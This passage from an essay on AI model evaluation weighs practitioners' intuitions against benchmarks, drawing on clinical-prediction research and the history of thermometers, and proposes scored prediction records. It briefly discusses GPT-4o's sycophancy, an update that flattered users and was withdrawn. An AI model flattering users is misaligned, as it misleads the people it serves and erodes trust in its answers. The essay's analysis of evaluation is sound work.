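Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In a study published in 1970, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians use a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's judgments from the test's 11 scales. Although each equation was based only on the clinician's own judgments, it was almost always more accurate than the clinician on new cases.

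A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let *R* be the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the equation's, and *m* the correlation between the equation's verdicts and the truth. The remainder is the part of the judge's verdicts that the equation can't predict, and *c* is its correlation with the truth. The judge's own correlation with the truth is then

*r* = *mR* + *c*√(1 − *R*²).

If *R* is 0.8 and *m* is 0.5, *r* equals 0.4 + 0.6*c*. When the remainder is pure noise (*c* = 0), the judge's *r* is 0.4, worse than the equation's 0.5. The judge does better than the equation if the remainder includes enough real information the equation omits to raise *c* above about 0.17.

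Goldberg's result suggests that his clinicians' remainders were mostly noise. They all worked from the same 11 numbers, so they had little else to notice. A maintainer who reads a patch can notice anything in it, including a fault nobody has thought to list, so the maintainer's remainder may be worth much more.

Kahneman and Klein also list five requirements for using a formula: an adequate set of variables, a reliable criterion to predict, a body of similar cases, a benefit that justifies the cost, and little risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. When practitioners first notice a new fault in AI models, the variables and the criterion are usually missing. Goodhart's law threatens the last requirement even when the others are met. Meehl's findings are therefore a reason for caution when a judge has agreed to a list of criteria, sees the total and then overrules it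 on a feeling, but they don't justify dismissing a complaint because the model scores well on a test of something else.

### How thermometers came to correct the senses

A benchmark for a newly noticed quality has to agree partly with practitioners' judgments, or nobody would believe it measures that quality. But if it had to agree completely, it could never show that any of those judgments were wrong. The makers of the first thermometers faced the same difficulty, which the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang examines in *Inventing Temperature*.

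Marking a scale on a thermometer requires a fixed point, something that always happens at the same temperature. But without a thermometer, it is hard to know that the temperature is the same each time. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture slides on Chang's book, lists early candidates for fixed points, including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water in which a person could hold a hand still. In 1693, the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards "without any agreement or reference to one another". People who vibe-test models with private sets of prompts similarly lack a shared standard.

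Chang's answer begins with sensation. People could feel that one thing was hotter than another, and they found that fluid in a tube expanded when they felt more heat. This gave them the thermoscope, an instrument that shows which of two things is hotter but gives no numbers. They could use it to look for phenomena that stayed at a constant temperature, and then use those to mark a numbered scale.

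The thermoscope needed only "sufficient agreement" with sensation, so its readings could sometimes contradict what people felt. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in the same lukewarm water, it will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives one reading for that water, and people believe it over their hands. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarizes it, people start from an imperfect position and use the results of their inquiry to correct it.

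Chatbot Arena's voters came to expect more of models, while their comparisons between models stayed stable. Their standards shifted much as a hand that has been in hot water feels lukewarm water as cold. Chatbot Arena provides only comparisons, like a thermoscope, which shows whether one thing is warmer than another but has no scale.

The first standards were also less fixed than they seemed. In 1812, Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100°C in a metal one. Jean-André De Luc shook a flask of water for four weeks to remove the dissolved air, and it then didn't boil until 112.2°C. According to NYU's slides, the boiling point still worked as a standard because water normally contains air, vessels are normally a little rough or dirty, and nobody had reason to do anything strange to them. The temperature of steam was steadier than that of the water,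 but even it turned out to depend on dust in the air.

A benchmark that later fails under Goodhart's law may likewise have been accurate only under circumstances that nobody had written down, because nobody had yet disturbed them.

Measures that agree in clear cases can still disagree elsewhere. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. But according to Chang's figures, given by NYU, when the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. Similarly, two benchmarks could agree about a useless model and an excellent one but rank the models in between quite differently. A practitioner's impression may be too coarse to settle a dispute over a few points, just as touch is too coarse to tell whether 44 or 50 is right.

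The comparison with temperature has limits. Developers change their models in response to benchmarks, but a thermometer has no such effect on water. Temperature could also be put on one scale, while good writing may consist of several qualities that people weigh differently. Progress on measuring temperature was also slow. The Royal Society of London formed a committee to recommend fixed points in 1776, 83 years after Halley's complaint. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) describes how much scientists had to settle before measuring temperature became routine, including how to compare different instruments. AI models are replaced within months, so evaluators have far less time to settle such questions.

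### Noticing and scoring

The examples of Kahneman and Klein's nurses, Goldberg's clinicians and Chang's thermometers suggest dividing the work between experts and a fixed procedure. With enough practice and feedback, experts can be good at noticing which features matter, but they are often poor at combining those features the same way each time. They can therefore propose what a measure should contain and catch its obvious mistakes, while the procedure does the scoring.

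Suppose a maintainer says that a good patch reuses existing code, leaves unrelated files alone and includes a test that would have caught the bug. She rejects a patch on Monday because it copies 40 lines, then accepts one that copies 50 on Friday, when she is tired and behind schedule. A program that checks for copied lines would treat both patches the same way. If the program rejected a patch in which the copying was harmless, she could explain why and change the rule.

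FrontierCode, which uses software to apply a rubric based on maintainers' criteria, comes closest to this arrangement. Such a rubric could probably remove some inconsistency, since METR's maintainers rejected some human patches that their own projects had once merged. Some of those rejections could also reflect differences between reviewers, or standards that had changed since the original merge.

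But an LLM judge is only partly a fixed procedure. Aegisdottir (2006) describes the statistical method as potentially 100% reproducible, because the same data always give the same result. An LLM that decides whether code is readable makes its own judgment, which can vary between runs or favor a particular style. In Meehl's terms, it is more like the clinician than the equation. Counting changed lines or running a test is much closer to the fixed procedure Meehl had in mind.

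The list of criteria can also be incomplete. The Remote Labor Index dropped its rubrics because work could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional. Evaluators were noticing something real that the rubrics left out, so *c* in the equation above was probably well above zero. For work like this, an overall verdict from several independent judges may be better than a rubric. Averaging their verdicts removes much of each judge's noise, and nobody has to list what matters. GDPval uses this approach, with professionals comparing whole deliverables blind.

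Goldberg's method could help decide between the two. A researcher could have professionals score deliverables on a rubric and also give an overall verdict, then fit an equation that predicts each professional's verdict from their rubric scores. If the equation predicted the client's later satisfaction better than the professional did, the rubric would capture most of what mattered. If the professional did better, the researcher could ask what they had noticed in the cases where they and the equation disagreed, much as researchers learned the signs of infection from the nurses.

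### Seven conditions and eight cases

Psychology and the eight cases suggest seven conditions that might affect how much to trust a judgment. The table shows how they apply to the people whose judgment was at issue in each case. "Feedback" means that these people normally find out whether similar judgments were right. "Partly" in the entry for an optimized proxy means that developers were mostly optimizing for scores that covered other qualities.

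| Case and judges | Visible in the output | Judge has feedback | No test yet | Proxy optimized | Shows only over long use | Blind to source | Can see the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: OpenAI's testers | Partly | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear |
| GPT-4.5: early admirers | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | Sometimes |
| Chatbot Arena: voters | Partly | No | In 2023 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
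| SWE-bench Verified: maintainers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| METR's trial: developers | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| FrontierCode: maintainers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| GDPval: professionals | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Vibe-testing: users | Partly | Partly | Often | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Often |

FrontierCode's maintainers count as blind because they write their criteria before the model produces its patch. They count as partly seeing alternatives because they compare sample solutions of different quality. The slowdown in METR's trial counts as a long-use fault because it appeared only in averages over many tasks.

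If no test exists for a quality, or if models have been optimized for a proxy of it, scores may be uninformative. That is a reason to consult people, but it doesn't make them right. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test when its testers sensed the fault in GPT-4o. GPT-4.5's admirers also had no good test to rely on, but Karpathy's blind poll mostly went against them. The developers in METR's study believed that AI was speeding them up before anyone had timed this kind of work.

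Whether practitioners' judgment is reliable seems to depend mostly on whether the quality is visible in the output. METR's two studies come close to a controlled comparison, since both involved experienced contributors to open-source projects. The maintainers could see the code they rejected, which had passed the tests, while the developers who misjudged their own speed had to imagine working without AI. But the studies involved different people, and no later measurement has confirmed that the maintainers were right to reject the code.

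Seeing a model's output isn't enough to judge it well, partly because people also need feedback on their judgments. Anyone can read GPT-4.5's prose, but an admirer who overrates it suffers no consequence, whereas a maintainer who accepts bad code may have to repair it. OpenAI's testers are a less clear case, because they could read users' complaints after each launch but would learn much less about an update the company held back.

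Hiding models' names protects judges from being swayed by reputation, and showing them another answer for comparison protects against shifts in their own standards. Chatbot Arena does both, but its public votes reward appealing answers, and some voters still preferred an answer with a factual error. Hiding the names doesn't help a voter who doesn't know the relevant fact, such as the size of a cake pan. The same protections are more useful in GDPval because its graders know the work.

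Most judges miss faults that appear only over long use, and even people with long experience of a model can miss them. Some of the users who protested against GPT-4o's removal had relied on it for months, so they knew it far better than a tester could after a few days, but they may also have grown attached to its flattery. A maintainer's long experience is different because they have seen the later effects of many past changes, and most of those changes had nothing to do with the model under review.

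Vibe-testing fits the conditions best when users try their own tasks on two models side by side and then use the results. It fits them badly when someone who knows the new model's name tries a few new prompts on it and compares it with a memory of the old one. In the study that turned user profiles into automated tests, the preferred model changed with the user, so even a sound judgment may apply only to the person who made it.

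Eight cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes. Seven conditions that either hold or fail can combine in 128 ways, and several of the entries above are debatable. FrontierCode, GDPval and vibe-testing also have no later outcome that could show whether the judges were right. The evidence that feedback is a condition comes mainly from psychology, where researchers could compare many professions. The cases here show only that it is a plausible condition for AI models too.

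### Remembered successes and forgotten false alarms

A skeptic could object that people remember the times when judgment beat the measures and forget the rest. The April update to GPT-4o became famous because OpenAI withdrew it. If testers had disliked an update that users were happy with, hardly anyone outside the company would know about the testers' doubts. Lambert's example of Claude 3.7, which felt odd but was mostly sound, is much less well known.

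If enough people make predictions, some will look skilled by luck. If 1,000 people each tossed a coin to call ten model releases good or bad, about 11 of them would get at least nine right. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by chance are prone to an illusion of skill, and that many of the business leaders celebrated in books for their gut feelings owe more to luck than to genius.

The eight cases can't answer this objection because they aren't a random sample of the times practitioners disagreed with a score. METR's productivity trial is the only case in which the judges recorded numerical forecasts before the measurement, and the one in which they were most clearly wrong. One trial could be an exception, but if selective memory were making practitioners look good, we would expect their record to look worse where their forecasts were written down in advance.

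Tetlock's study of political forecasts suggests a remedy, which is to collect predictions first and score them later. For AI models, each entry should name the judge, the exact model version, the model it is compared with, and the quality being judged. It should also give a probability, a date, and a result that would count against the prediction. "There is a 60% chance that complaints about tone will double within a month" can be scored, unlike "it feels slightly off". Someone other than the judge should keep the record, which must include false alarms, missed faults, and cases where the judge expected no difference.

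A common way to score such predictions is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If one update in ten has a serious fault, someone who always says 10% gets an average of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09, without examining any of the updates. A tester whose average is above 0.09 has done worse than someone who knows only the overall rate of faults.

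One could test whether practitioners' judgments are more accurate than benchmarks by looking only at the pairs of models on which they disagree. If a practitioner prefers A but B scores higher on the benchmark, a later result that separates the models will show which ranking was right. A practitioner who is right in 70% of these disagreements would be two standard errors above chance after 25 of them, and one who is right in 60% would need 100. A good chance of detecting the difference would require about twice as many. A single user is unlikely to accumulate that many quickly, but a company with 20 testers could, as long as it didn't count 20 opinions about the same pair of models as 20 independent results.

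The later result must not depend on the original judgment. If a practitioner predicts that a model writes better code and then writes the rubric that confirms it, the result shows only that the practitioner is consistent. Someone else should design the test, or the prediction should concern an outcome the practitioner doesn't control, such as how often the model's code needs repair after it's merged.

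Predictions that people act on are the hardest to score. If a tester's warning stops a launch, the public never uses the model and the warning can't come true. A company could still give a separate team a mix of updates it held back and updates the testers approved, without saying which ones the testers had doubted. The team might miss a fault that only millions of users would reveal, so finding no fault would be weaker evidence that an update was sound than a successful launch would be. But the review would give the testers some of the feedback that the nurses got from blood tests.
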